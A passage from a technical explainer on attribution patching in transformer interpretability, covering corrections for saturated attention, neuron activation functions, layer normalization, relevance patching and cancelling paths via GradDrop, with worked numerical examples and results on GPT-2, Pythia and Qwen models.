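where γⱼ is short for ∂M/∂αₙⱼ. The number b is the average of the gradients, weighted by the base attention. It is the same for every key, so the algorithm computes it once per query. The new weight α′ₙₜ comes from the log-odds identity. Each pair of a query and a key then takes a fixed number of operations, and there are at most T² pairs. On a 1,024-token prompt, this replaces roughly a billion operations per head with roughly a million, leaving aside constant factors.

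In the example, let the gradients on the three weights be 1, 0 and 2. Then b = 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.9, and the corrected estimate is 0.5 × (2 − 0.9) = 0.55. Multiplying each weight change by its gradient and adding the results gives the same number, −0.25 + 0.4 × 2 = 0.55.

The ordinary estimate for this query is αₙₜ(γₜ − b)Δs. A rise in weight from 0.2 to 0.6 requires Δs = 1.79, so the ordinary estimate is 0.2 × 1.1 × 1.79 = 0.39. The two formulas share the factor γₜ − b and differ only in how they treat the change in weight. The correction therefore can't reverse the sign of a single query's contribution, but it can reverse the sign of the total for a key if queries contribute in opposite directions.

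The algorithm does much of this arithmetic with logarithms because a saturated weight can be so close to 1 that a computer rounds 1 − αₙₜ to zero, which would make the division fail.

Kramár and colleagues estimate that correcting every query and key takes less compute than two forward passes. This raises the total for attribution patching from about four forward passes to under six.

### Missed queries and keys in Pythia-12B

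To test the correction, Kramár and colleagues patched the attention components of Pythia-12B one at a time and compared the true ranking with the estimated one. Each head's query, key, value and output at each position counted as a separate component. The clean prompt, used for the base run, named the city Barcelona and asked for its country. The source prompt named Beijing instead. The metric was the negative log-probability of "Spain".

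Ordinary attribution patching ranked many important components far too low, especially queries and keys. Patching many of these queries and keys changed at least one attention weight by a large amount, as expected if saturation were the cause.

The colours are weaker evidence than they look. A query or key can affect the output only by changing attention weights, so one with a large true effect will usually have caused a large change in attention, whether or not the softmax was saturated. The effect of the correction is more convincing because the correction changes only how the estimate handles the softmax, and it removed many of the false negatives. Adding GradDrop, the other part of AtP\*, which deals with cancelling paths, brought a smaller improvement on this prompt pair.

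These plots cover one pair of prompts in one model. The correction also helped when the same researchers averaged over 120 IOI pairs, and they recommend it for attention components whenever a study covers many prompt pairs. However, these results concern only rankings, not how close the corrected estimates came to the true effects.

Some queries need no correction because patching them has no effect. The Barcelona and Beijing prompts differ in a single token, so in the first layer every query outside that position is identical in both runs. A head with an unchanged query may still affect the result through its keys or values, which is one reason Kramár and colleagues also include the head's output as a component.

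### Neurons before and after the activation function

MLP neurons have a similar problem. As before, z is the number that enters the neuron's activation function f. GELU, a common activation function, is close to zero for very negative z and close to z itself for large positive z. Suppose z is −3 in the base run and +1 in the source run. The neuron's output rises by 0.845. The slope of GELU at −3 is slightly negative, so the gradient predicts a change of −0.048, which is too small and has the wrong sign. Adding the second-order term worsens the prediction to −0.296, because the function also curves downwards there.

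The reverse move produces an overestimate. The slope at +1 is 1.08, so the gradient predicts a fall of 4.33, but GELU falls by only 0.845 because its output levels off near zero.

ReLU, which sets negative inputs to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, is a more extreme case. At z = −3, its slope and all its higher derivatives are exactly zero, so no number of Taylor terms would predict what happens when z becomes positive. ReLU does keep the second-order terms small, as Molchanov and colleagues expected in the early pruning work, but the error can still be large if z crosses zero.

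The solution is simpler for neurons than for attention, because a researcher can define the component as the neuron's output f(z) instead of its input z. The true effect stays the same, but the activation difference f(z + δ) − f(z) then captures the activation function's effect exactly. Kramár and colleagues place their neuron components after the activation function for this reason.

If the metric rises by 2 for each unit of the neuron's output, the first-order estimate for moving the neuron's input from −3 to +1 is 2 × 0.845 = 1.69 when computed after the activation function and 2 × (−0.048) = −0.10 when computed before it.

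The query and key correction follows the same idea, but choosing a different component isn't enough. A neuron has only one input, so its output in the source run is the right replacement value. Attention weights depend on a query and many keys together, so a researcher has to recompute them for each patch.

The neuron experiments in *When Attribution Patching Lies* show how this choice compares with a second-order correction. The table sets the median errors, in per cent, beside those that remain after one HVP step:

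| Model | Before f | Before f, with HVP | After f | After f, with HVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 35.2 | 11.7 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 35.4 | 15.6 | 6.2 | 6.1 |

The HVP step removed 56–67% of the error before the activation function, a range that includes GPT-2 small, and 2–7% after it. Even so, moving the component to after the activation function works better than correcting it. In both Pythia models, the uncorrected error after the activation function is less than half of what remains before it with the HVP step. Moving the component also takes no extra backward pass. The paper nevertheless recommends a five-step HVP for neurons before the activation function. That may be useful to someone who needs the gradient at z for another purpose, but a researcher who only wants to know which neurons matter has no reason to place the components there.

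### Paths that end at a neuron

Moving the component doesn't always avoid the activation function. Edge patching measures one component's effect on the metric through one particular later component. If the later component is a neuron, the path passes through the neuron's activation function, which the usual estimate treats as linear.

Kramár and colleagues propose a correction for this case too. It linearly estimates how much the first component changes the neuron's input z, then applies f to the new input. The estimated effect of the edge is the difference between the new output and the base output, multiplied by the gradient at the neuron's output. If the first component moves z from −3 to +1, the estimate uses the correct output change of 0.845.

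When the components are single neurons, this correction takes no more multiplications than the ordinary estimate for edges. It takes many more when the receiving component is a whole MLP layer, because the calculation must go through every neuron in the layer. The AtP\* paper describes the correction as part of AtP\* for edges, but its experiments cover only individual components.

### Whether correcting one function is enough

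*When Attribution Patching Lies* argues that corrections like AtP\* are incomplete because most of the error comes from the network after the patched component. The results for neurons before the activation function count against this, and the paper has no direct evidence of how large the error is for queries and keys, or how much of it a query or key correction removes. Its attention experiments patch only head outputs, which come after the softmax. It also patches neurons, MLP layer outputs and residual streams, but none of these is immediately followed by an attention softmax whose saturation such a correction could repair.

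AtP\*'s query and key correction uses no second derivative, so the objection is also wrong to describe AtP\* as relying on local curvature. The correction's gradient is backpropagated through all of the later network, whereas the local correction that failed in the paper's test, ½f″(z)δ², leaves out everything after the activation function. That failure is therefore not evidence against the query and key correction.

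The results for head outputs do help to show what the correction leaves behind. A head's weighted average of values is h = Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ. Patching a query changes the weights but not the values, so h changes in exact proportion to the changes in the weights. The gradient on each weight is ∇M(h)·vⱼ, and the corrected estimate becomes

g_Q = ∇M(h) · Σⱼ (α′ⱼ − αⱼ)vⱼ = ∇M(h) · (h′ − h)

where h′ is the head's output after the query patch. This is ordinary attribution patching applied to the head's output. The correction has removed all of the error from the head's own softmax, and the remaining error comes entirely from the network after the head.

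The errors for head outputs therefore give a rough idea of this remainder. They were small for the median head but averaged 18% over the five most important heads in GPT-2 small on IOI. So the objection is right that correcting the softmax leaves some error, which may not be small for important heads. The estimate is rough because patching a head's whole output also brings in the values from the source run and usually makes a different change from patching its query.

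Replacing the query and key correction with an HVP would be a mistake, though. When x moves from −6 to +2, the second-order term recovers very little of the change in attention. A better approach would probably be to recompute the attention weights first and then add the second-order term for the resulting change in the head's output. With d = h′ − h, this gives

∇M(h)·d + ½ dᵀHd

where H is the matrix of second derivatives at the head's output. The first term avoids the saturated softmax, and the second accounts for some of the later curvature. It would need an HVP for each query, so it makes sense only for a short list, where exact patching takes less computation anyway. Neither paper tests this combination.

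*When Attribution Patching Lies* compares its method directly with AtP\*, and AtP\* does worse, but the comparison uses a reimplementation that differs from the original. The original query and key correction changes only the estimates for queries and keys and leaves the backward pass as it is. The reimplementation changes how gradients pass backward through the softmax, which also affects the estimates for other components. It also uses a different version of GradDrop. Even an exact copy of the code would not have tested the original query and key correction, because the comparison covers only head outputs and neurons.

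This narrow scope is a weakness of the original correction. Suppose an early head writes information into the residual stream, and a later head uses it to form a query. The method corrects the estimate for patching the later query but not the estimate for patching the early head's output, even if the early head's effect passes through the same saturated softmax. Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small, the false negative that one HVP step partly repaired, would keep its original low estimate under the query and key correction.

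*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) uses a technique that could help measure how much of the error in head outputs comes from later attention in this way. The technique is to repeat a patching run with the attention weights in the patched layer and all later layers frozen at their base values, and count the part of the effect that disappears as running through attention. The paper applies this to learned directions in the residual stream and finds that patching one direction often changes the output more than patching the whole state, mostly through attention. For attribution patching, a researcher could freeze the attention weights in both the patching run and the gradient calculation. If the estimates then matched the true effects much more closely, later attention would be responsible for most of the error.

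## Layer normalization and the rules that replace its gradient

Every path from a patched component to the output passes through layer normalization at least once, because the model normalizes the residual stream before each attention layer, each MLP and the unembedding.

The standard version subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. A common variant, RMSNorm, skips the mean. A linear estimate handles the mean, the gain and the bias exactly. The division is harder because the divisor depends on the vector itself. Apart from a constant factor and a tiny number ε that prevents division by zero, the division is

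n(v) = v/|v|

This keeps the direction of v and sets its length to one.

### The gradient of a normalized vector

Suppose v changes by a small vector w. Its length then changes by about (v·w)/|v|. By the quotient rule, the normalized vector changes by about

w/|v| − v(v·w)/|v|³

Writing u for v/|v| turns this into

(1/|v|) · [w − (u·w)u]

The term (u·w)u is the part of w parallel to v. The Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives, is therefore (I − uuᵀ)/|v|. It removes the part of a change parallel to v and divides the rest by |v|. This is correct for small changes, because a step along v changes the length of v but not its direction, and normalization discards the length.

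As a possible fix for large patches, Nanda suggested treating |v| as a constant during the backward pass. The Jacobian is then I/|v|, which keeps the parallel part. The forward pass stays the same, and in most software the change takes one instruction, which stops the gradient from flowing through the divisor.

The vector v = (10, 0) normalizes to (1, 0). Replacing it with (0, 10), a change of δ = (−10, 10), changes the output to (0, 1). The gradient drops the −10 because it is parallel to v, and divides the 10 by 10, so the predicted output is (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1). If the scale is instead held fixed at 10, the prediction is (0, 10)/10 = (0, 1), which is exact.

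If v is instead doubled to (20, 0), the output remains (1, 0). The gradient correctly predicts no change because δ is parallel to v. The fixed scale predicts (2, 0), an error of one unit.

| New value of v | True output | Gradient | Fixed scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 10) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (20, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| (11, 1) | (0.996, 0.091) | (1, 0.1) | (1.1, 0.1) |
| (0, 15) | (0, 1) | (1, 1.5) | (0, 1.5) |

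For the small change to (11, 1), the gradient's error is 0.01 and the fixed scale's is 0.10. For the change to (0, 15), both approximations are wrong, but the fixed scale's error of 0.5 is less than half of the gradient's. The gradient would give a false negative for the change to (0, 10) if the metric depended only on the first coordinate, because the true effect is −1 and the gradient predicts 0.

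A second-order term doesn't repair such a large rotation. *Stochastic Scaling Limits and Synchronization by Noise in Deep Transformer Models* (2026) derives this term for a vector v of length one as

−(v·w)w⊥ − ½|w⊥|²v

where w⊥ is the part of w perpendicular to v. After dividing everything by 10 to match the example, the term reduces the error for (11, 1) from 0.010 to 0.001. For (0, 10), it turns the prediction of (1, 1) into (0.5, 2), and the error rises from 1 to 1.12. The same paper limits the first-order error to 3|w|² divided by the square of the vector's shortest length on the way from v to v + w. This limit is useless when the path passes close to zero, where a short step can reverse the vector's direction.

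Kramár and colleagues compared the two treatments on a toy model that consists of n(v) alone. Set the length of the base vector to one, let x be the component of the source vector along it, and let θ be the angle between the two. From their formulas, the squared error of the gradient minus the squared error of the fixed scale works out as

(1 − x)(1 + x − 2 cos θ)

A positive value means the fixed scale does better. If the two vectors have the same length, x equals cos θ and the expression becomes (1 − cos θ)², which is never negative. The fixed scale also does better at any angle above 60 degrees, unless the source vector is more than twice as long as the base. When the source is close to the base, the gradient usually does better. Kramár and colleagues did not test this on a real model.

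### Small patches and whole-stream patches

In a space with many dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular. For random directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, the cosine of the angle is typically around 1/√768, or 0.036. The residual stream holds a lot of information unrelated to the task, so Nanda expects the change from a small patch, such as one head's output, to be nearly perpendicular to the stream. The two treatments then almost agree, because there is hardly any parallel part to remove or keep. If the change is also short compared with the stream, both are accurate. For a perpendicular change a tenth as long as the stream, the normalized vector moves by about 0.1 and either treatment is off by 0.005.

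Patching the whole stream is different, because the change is v′ − v, where v′ is the source stream. Even if v′ is unrelated to v, the change isn't, since it takes all of v away. For two streams of equal length, the cosine between the change and v is

−√((1 − c)/2)

where c is the cosine between v and v′. At c = 0 this is −0.71. At c = 0.9 it is −0.22, still about six times the size expected by chance.

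The resulting error is easy to calculate at the end of the model. Suppose a researcher patches the stream at the final position, just before the last normalization. Apart from the bias, the logit difference is a linear function of the normalized vector, and for streams of equal length the error of the gradient is

E = −(1 − c)M(a)

For example, if the metric is −3 in the base run and +3 in the source run, the true effect is 6. The gradient predicts 5.7 if c is 0.9, and 3 if c is 0. The fixed scale gives 6 in both cases.

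Nanda expected patches near the final layer to work almost perfectly, because the model is nearly linear from there on. When they didn't, Nanda blamed normalization. By this formula, the last normalization could cause a serious error only if the two streams pointed in quite different directions, which is doubtful for two prompts that differ in one name. A difference in length would also cause an error.

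### When a fixed scale hides an effect

Nanda considers fixing the scale sound as long as the model doesn't use normalization to compute anything, but leaves open whether models do. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, examined one such use in GPT-2 Medium, by confidence neurons. These neurons are in the last MLP and have large output weights, but affect all logits almost equally. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but these neurons can also increase the norm of the residual stream. Normalization then scales down everything else in the stream, which makes the prediction less certain.

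Mean ablation of any of the three strongest confidence neurons increased the model's loss, but not in a version of the model without layer normalization. A researcher who held the normalization scale fixed would therefore estimate that these neurons hardly matter, so holding it fixed can itself cause false negatives.

A fixed scale can also be inaccurate for attention heads. Direct logit attribution is a common way to estimate a head's direct effect, which is the part that reaches the output without passing through later components. It divides the head's output by the stored scale of the final normalization and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix. This estimates the effect of removing the head while holding the scale of that one normalization fixed. Baroni and colleagues compared this estimate with the true direct effect on the logit of the correct token, using 1,000 sequences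 of 512 tokens. In GPT-2 small, the average error was 49% of the average size of the true effects, but it was zero without layer normalization.

Removing a head slightly changes the length of the residual stream, so layer normalization rescales everything else in the stream. This rescaling is one cause of self-repair. If the correct token has a logit of 15 and the stream becomes 1% shorter, the rest of the stream raises that logit by about 0.15, which may be as much as the head contributes. A logit difference of 3 would rise by only 0.03, so holding the scale fixed is probably safer when measuring a logit difference than a single logit. The ordinary gradient includes this rescaling to first order.

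The ordinary gradient is therefore the better default for single heads and neurons. The fixed scale suits whole residual streams that have similar lengths but point in different directions. Kramár and colleagues reach much the same view from their toy model, and expect the fixed scale to be unhelpful for almost all the components in their study.

They do suggest fixing the scale for edges between neurons, where it saves computation. The connection between two neurons is then a product of weight matrices divided by a number. The product can be computed once and reused at every token, which replaces a long sum with one multiplication. However, the stored products take up many times more space than the MLP weights.

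### GPT-2 with layer normalization removed

If normalization caused most of the error in whole-stream patching, a model without it should give much better estimates. Baroni and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small. They replaced the divisor in each normalization with a fixed average, which makes the operation linear. Replacing every divisor at once ruins the model, so they replaced one at a time and trained the model after each replacement, for 300 steps in all. An added penalty kept the scale of the stream similar across positions.

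The finished model had a loss of 3.08 on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The original GPT-2 small had 3.10, and a control model that received the same number of training steps but kept its normalization had 3.01.

They then ran activation patching and attribution patching on all three models with 480 IOI prompts, each paired with versions that had the names in other orders. They patched the residual stream before each layer, where attribution patching is known to be poor. For each layer, they summed the absolute errors over all token positions in the control model and subtracted the sum for the model without normalization, so a positive score means that removing normalization reduced the error. The average score over the layers was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082. The errors were therefore slightly larger without normalization, but the difference is small compared with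 the variation between layers.

Baroni and colleagues conclude that the limits of attribution patching probably come from other nonlinear operations. Their result shows that removing the division is not enough to make the estimate accurate. It is weaker evidence about how much error normalization causes in the original model, because removing normalization also affects the rest of the network. In the original model, a patch that doubles the length of the residual stream vector at some position leaves the input to the next layer unchanged. Without normalization, the same patch doubles that input, which can push attention weights and activation functions into regions where they curve more sharply. Removing normalization may therefore have increased the error from these other operations.

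An average over layers could also hide an improvement in the last few layers, where Nanda's complaint was most specific. A more direct test would keep the original model and compare the ordinary gradient with the fixed-scale gradient on the same patches.

### Conservation and relevance collapse

The fixed scale also comes from methods that explain a prediction by dividing it among the parts of the input. One such method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), starts with a score at the output and passes it backward through the network, using a rule for each kind of layer. The rules aim to keep the total score the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation.

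One simple way to assign scores is to multiply each activation by its gradient, as in the pruning methods but without taking the absolute value. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, proved that this breaks conservation at every layer normalization. If R_out is the total score after the normalization, the total before it is

R_in = ε/(ε + Var) · R_out

where Var is the variance of the entries. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.00001, about one part in 100,000 of the total is left. Ali and colleagues call this relevance collapse.

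The collapse occurs because multiplying the gradient by v estimates the effect of a change parallel to v, and the Jacobian removes changes in that direction. Shrinking the whole stream by half has almost no effect on the output, so the gradient estimate for shrinking it to zero is also close to zero. Individual entries can still receive large scores, but the positive and negative ones cancel in the total.

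The LN-rule in *XAI for Transformers* treats the divisor as a constant, which is the same correction as Nanda's. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that this makes the layer linear. The rule is therefore easy to apply, because multiplying the activations by the ordinary gradient of the modified layer gives its scores.

Conservation is a different goal from accuracy, though, because it requires the scores to add up to the output, while the true effects of patching components one at a time need not add up to any particular total.

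### Relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, used rules from LRP to estimate patching effects. Relevance patching, or RelP, replaces the gradient in attribution patching with a coefficient ρ:

g_RelP = ρ·δ

A modified backward pass on the base run gives ρ for every component, so the method still takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Each kind of module has its own rule:

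| Module | Rule | Change to the backward pass | Models that used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | LN-rule | Hold the divisor constant | All |
| GELU or SiLU activation function | Identity rule | Write f(z) as z·s(z) and hold s(z) constant | All |
| Linear map | 0-rule | None | All |
| Multiplicative gate | Half-rule | Halve the gradient through the product | Qwen2, Gemma 2 |
| Attention | AH-rule | Hold the attention weights constant | None |

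Multiplicative gates multiply two activations together and occur in the MLPs of many newer models. LRP also has variants for linear maps that reduce noise or favour positive contributions, but these experiments used the plain version.

Leaving out the AH-rule was sensible for patching. The rule treats attention weights as constants, so the backward pass would assign nothing to queries and keys, and a component's estimate would omit its effect on what later heads attend to. Without the rule, however, the backward pass uses the ordinary gradient of the attention softmax, so saturated attention can still cause the same false negatives.

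RelP is no longer a Taylor estimate, because ρ is not the derivative of the metric. The identity rule is a clear example. It replaces the slope of the activation function at z with f(z)/z, the slope of a straight line from the origin to the curve. For GELU at z = 1, this is 0.84 instead of 1.08, or 22% too low. A Taylor estimate becomes relatively more accurate as the change shrinks, but this one remains 22% too low however small the change is. For the whole model, the error includes a first-order part,

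(∇M(a) − ρ)·δ

which ordinary attribution patching doesn't have.

The straight line is exact when the new value of z is zero. The half-rule is similarly exact when both factors of a product xy are set to zero. It predicts that the product falls by xy, which is correct, while the ordinary gradient predicts 2xy. The LN-rule also gives the right answer when the whole stream becomes zero, because ε keeps the output at zero there. So these rules give the effect of setting a module's whole input to zero, but RelP multiplies the resulting coefficients by a difference between two prompts. The derivation doesn't guarantee that the result will be close to the true effect.

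For the earlier neuron whose input moves from −3 to +1, the identity rule predicts that the output will rise by 0.005, but it actually rises by 0.845. The prediction has the right sign, unlike the gradient's, but the neuron would still be a false negative.

### How well relevance patching matches activation patching

The case for RelP therefore rests on measurements. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used 100 pairs of IOI prompts, with the two names swapped between the prompts of each pair, and used the logit difference as the metric. For both attribution patching (AP in the table) and RelP, they computed the Pearson correlation between the estimates and the true effects, which they measured by activation patching. The correlation is 1 if the estimates are an increasing linear function of the true effects and near 0 if there is no linear relation.

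| Model | MLP outputs: AP | RelP | Attention outputs: AP | RelP | Residual stream: AP | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 | 0.993 | 0.961 | 0.982 | 0.671 | 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 | 0.967 | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.728 | 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.695 | 0.874 |
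| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.965 | 0.684 | 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.230 | 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.391 | 0.769 |

RelP has a higher correlation than attribution patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception is the attention outputs of GPT-2 Small, where attribution patching was already very good. The largest gain is for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, where the correlation rises from 0.006 to 0.956. The weakest results come from Qwen2-7B. No other model tested is close to that size, so it is hard to know whether size or something else about Qwen2-7B is responsible.

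Some of the gain for MLP outputs may come from a single layer. Nanda found that attribution patching worked badly for the first MLP in GPT-2 small, which acts as an extension of the token embedding, but well for the other MLPs. A few large effects can dominate a Pearson correlation, so a bad estimate for one influential layer can sharply lower the correlation, and correcting that estimate can restore it. The correlation also ignores uniform scaling, which doesn't affect rankings, so estimates that were all half the true size would still have a correlation of 1. But a high correlation across whole layer outputs is little evidence that an important neuron or head would rank high enough for a researcher to verify it.

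The comparison applies the rules together, so it doesn't show which of them helps. RelP raised the correlation for the residual stream of GPT-2 small from 0.753 to 0.968, yet removing layer normalization from the same model brought no improvement there. Both results could be right if the identity rule is responsible for most of RelP's gain, or if the model without normalization had new errors elsewhere. The difference could also arise because one study measured correlations and the other absolute errors. Running RelP with the LN-rule alone, and then with the identity rule alone, would help distinguish these explanations.

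Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used RelP to find circuits for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. The components were features from sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned features. The researchers kept the features with the largest estimates, replaced the rest with their averages, and measured how much of its performance the model retained on held-out sentences. RelP did about as well as integrated gradients with ten steps, which needs many more passes. This result is for whole circuits, which can work well even if some individual estimates are wrong.

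### Relevance rules in a steering method

Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, use similar rules to choose neurons for steering (changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations). Their "neurons" are single entries of the attention heads' outputs at the last token, and Qwen3-8B has 147,456 of them. To find the neurons that activate a task such as translation, they multiply a modified gradient by the average difference in activation between prompts with ten worked examples and prompts with none. They use the LN-rule "to avoid an effect estimation collapse", and apply the half-rule to both attention and gated MLPs.

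The collapse is a weaker reason to use the rule here than when explaining whole inputs. It affects the total score of an entire stream, but a change to one neuron is small and probably almost perpendicular to the stream, so the ordinary gradient should lose little of that change.

The modified gradient also leaves the rest of the nonlinearity in place. For English–French translation in Llama 3.2 3B, Ernst and colleagues sampled neurons from the 16 with the highest estimated effects and measured the effect of changing each one. Changing some of them lowered the logit of the correct word, although the estimate predicted an increase. The logit also varied nonlinearly with the strength of the change, and neurons in different layers interacted. Ernst and colleagues therefore use the estimate only as a starting point and recalculate the gradient as they adjust the intervention. Many neurons in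 the final sets were not among those the first estimate ranked highest.

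## Cancelling paths

A component can affect the output through several paths in the model, and the effects along these paths can have opposite signs. When they nearly cancel, the component's total effect is a small difference between large numbers, so a modest error in one of them can shrink the estimate to almost nothing. Kramár and colleagues identify this as a cause of false negatives separate from saturation.

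### Direct and indirect effects

Patching a component changes what later heads and MLPs read from the residual stream, and so changes their outputs too. The direct effect D is the change in the metric when we patch the component but hold the outputs of all later components at their base-run values. The indirect effect I is the rest, so

Δ = D + I

Direct and indirect effects can have opposite signs. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) gives the example of a birth-control pill that may cause thrombosis directly but also lowers the risk by preventing pregnancies, which can cause thrombosis too. In a language model, this can happen when later heads compensate for the patched component.

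Defining I as the remainder makes the sum exact, but it isn't the only reasonable definition in a nonlinear model. Pearl's indirect effect keeps the component at its base value and sets later components to the values they would take after the patch. Suppose M = x − 0.6z − 0.3xz, where z is a later component that copies x, and patching moves x from 0 to 1. The total effect is 0.1 and the direct effect, with z held at 0, is 1.0. The remainder is therefore −0.9, while Pearl's indirect effect is −0.6 because it omits the interaction between x and z. *Decomposition of Total Effect with the Notion of Natural Counterfactual Interaction Effect* (2020) shows that Pearl's indirect effect also gives an exact sum if the direct effect is measured with z already at its new value. In this example, that direct effect is 0.7, and adding −0.6 gives the total of 0.1.

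### A small error in a large path

Take a component with a direct effect of 1.00 and an indirect effect of −0.90, so the true total is 0.10. Suppose the gradient gets the direct part right but overstates the indirect part by 11%, at −0.999. The estimate is then

g = 1.00 − 0.999 = 0.001

which is a hundred times too small.

An 11% error in the indirect effect would matter much less if the direct and indirect effects had the same sign. With an indirect effect of +0.90, the estimated total would be 1.999 instead of 1.90, about 5% too large. In general, a relative error r in the indirect effect I produces a relative error of r·|I/Δ| in the total effect Δ. When the indirect effect is −0.90, |I/Δ| is 9, so an 11% error becomes 99%.

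| Gradient's error in the indirect part | Estimate (true effect 0.10) |
|---|---|
| Understated by 11% | 0.199 |
| Overstated by 5% | 0.055 |
| Overstated by 11% | 0.001 |
| Overstated by 20% | −0.080 |
| Overstated by 30% | −0.170 |

A larger error can do less damage to the ranking. Researchers rank components by |g|, so an estimate of −0.080 has the wrong sign but puts the component roughly where it belongs. The estimate falls below a tenth of the true effect in magnitude only if the gradient overstates the indirect part by between 10% and 12.2%. Any one component is unlikely to fall in that range, but a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons has many chances to produce such a false negative. The query and key correction doesn't help, because the error arises in later layers.

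Second derivatives can reveal some of these cases. *When Attribution Patching Lies* proposes a reliability score, defined as the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first-order estimate. If the missing 0.099 in the example were entirely second-order, the score would be 99, and the component would stand out. However, a component with hardly any effect can also get a high score, because its estimate is close to zero. The paper advises looking at the absolute size of the possible error in such cases.

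### GradDrop

GradDrop, the part of AtP\* that deals with cancellation, removes one layer at a time from the backward pass. It relies on the gradient being a sum over paths. Each path from a component to the output goes through some set of later layers and bypasses the others along the residual stream. With three later layers, there are eight such sets, including the empty set for the direct path. The estimate g is the sum of their contributions.

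The two forward passes are the same as before. Then, for each layer ℓ of the model's L layers, GradDrop runs a backward pass with the gradient on that layer's output set to zero. Nothing flows back through the layer, so the resulting estimate g_ℓ leaves out every path that uses it. This is equivalent to holding the layer's output at its base value. The final score is

(1/(L − 1)) · Σ |g_ℓ|

where the sum runs over all L layers. This is the average of the absolute estimates, multiplied by L/(L − 1). The scaling makes up for the component's own layer. Dropping that layer always gives an estimate of zero, because the component reaches the residual stream only through the layer's output. A component with nothing but a direct effect gets the same estimate from each of the other L − 1 passes, so its score equals |g|.

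Suppose a single later layer carries the whole indirect path of the earlier example. Dropping that path leaves the direct effect of 1.00. The table shows the calculation for a model with 10 layers and one with 36, the number in Pythia-12B.

| Layer dropped | Estimate | Passes, 10 layers | Passes, 36 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The component's own | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The one with the indirect path | 1.000 | 1 | 1 |
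| Any other | 0.001 | 8 | 34 |
| **Sum of absolute estimates** | | 1.008 | 1.034 |
| **Score** | | 0.112 | 0.030 |

The score of 0.112 is close to the true effect of 0.10 only by coincidence. Nearly all of it is the direct effect divided by L − 1, so it falls to 0.030 in the deeper model. If the indirect path runs through two layers in sequence, the score in the 10-layer model doubles to 0.22, because dropping either layer leaves an effect of 1.00.

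GradDrop roughly restores the component's rank. It moves the component from among those with estimates of 0.001 to among those with estimates of 0.03 or 0.11, where a researcher is much more likely to verify it.

GradDrop can lower the scores of other components, but usually not by much. If a component's effect depends on k later layers, the passes that drop other layers preserve at least (L − 1 − k)/(L − 1) of its ordinary estimate, which is 86% when k = 5 and L = 36. GradDrop can also create false positives, because a component whose paths really cancel to zero will get a sizeable score. Kramár and colleagues think it generally unlikely that GradDrop would inflate an estimate more than threefold.

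Dropping whole layers can't undo the cancellation that occurs when two heads in the same layer pass on opposite effects, because every pass either keeps both heads or removes both.

An alternative that takes less compute is to block several layers in one backward pass. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) blocks the gradient through all later MLPs when it ranks neurons with RelP. This avoids crediting both an earlier neuron and a later one that passes on its effect. On Pythia-1B, the rankings with and without the block share 42 of their top 50 neurons, but only 356 of their top 1,024. The treatment of indirect paths therefore matters little for the top neurons but a great deal further down, where false negatives are. As the paper acknowledges, the block underrates neurons that work through later MLPs. GradDrop is less prone to this problem because a path through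 one later layer is missing from only two of its passes.

### The corrected neurons in Pythia-12B

Kramár and colleagues tested GradDrop on the MLP neurons of Pythia-12B, using the Barcelona and Beijing prompts. It greatly improved the ranks of the largest false negatives. To check whether cancellation had caused these false negatives, they computed the direct-effect ratio, |D|/|Δ|, from true effects. This ratio is 10 in the example above.

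The most significant false negatives that GradDrop corrected had ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The median ratio was 0 across all neurons and 0.77 across those with a direct effect. The median of 0 is unsurprising because neurons at earlier token positions can affect the prediction at the last position only through later attention heads.

The two high ratios fit the explanation well. At a ratio of 12.2, the indirect effect is 11 to 13 times as large as the total, so an error of 8–9% in the indirect part is enough to reduce the estimated total to zero. At 5.35, the error would have to be 16–23%. But the ratios are not evidence that the gradient estimates had errors this large. Checking that would require comparing the estimated direct and indirect effects with the true ones.

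The ratio of 0 cannot come from cancellation between direct and indirect effects, because that neuron has no direct effect. Two indirect paths probably cancelled instead. If one later layer contributes +1.00 and another −0.90, with the same 11% overstatement, dropping either layer leaves the other's contribution uncancelled. The score in a 10-layer model is then 0.22.

GradDrop's success with this neuron is some evidence that its paths have opposing signs. If all of a neuron's paths had the same sign, dropping a layer could only shrink its estimate, and the score could never exceed |g|. The published result is a rise in rank, not in score, but a drastic rise would be hard to explain without opposing paths. Cancellation between any two paths is therefore a more accurate description of this failure.

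The direct-effect ratio is a poor general test for cancellation, since it can be 0 with no cancellation or a lot of it. Kramár and colleagues use it only for components with a direct connection to the output. The separate estimates g_ℓ would be more informative, because any g_ℓ much larger than g indicates opposing paths, whether or not one of them is direct.

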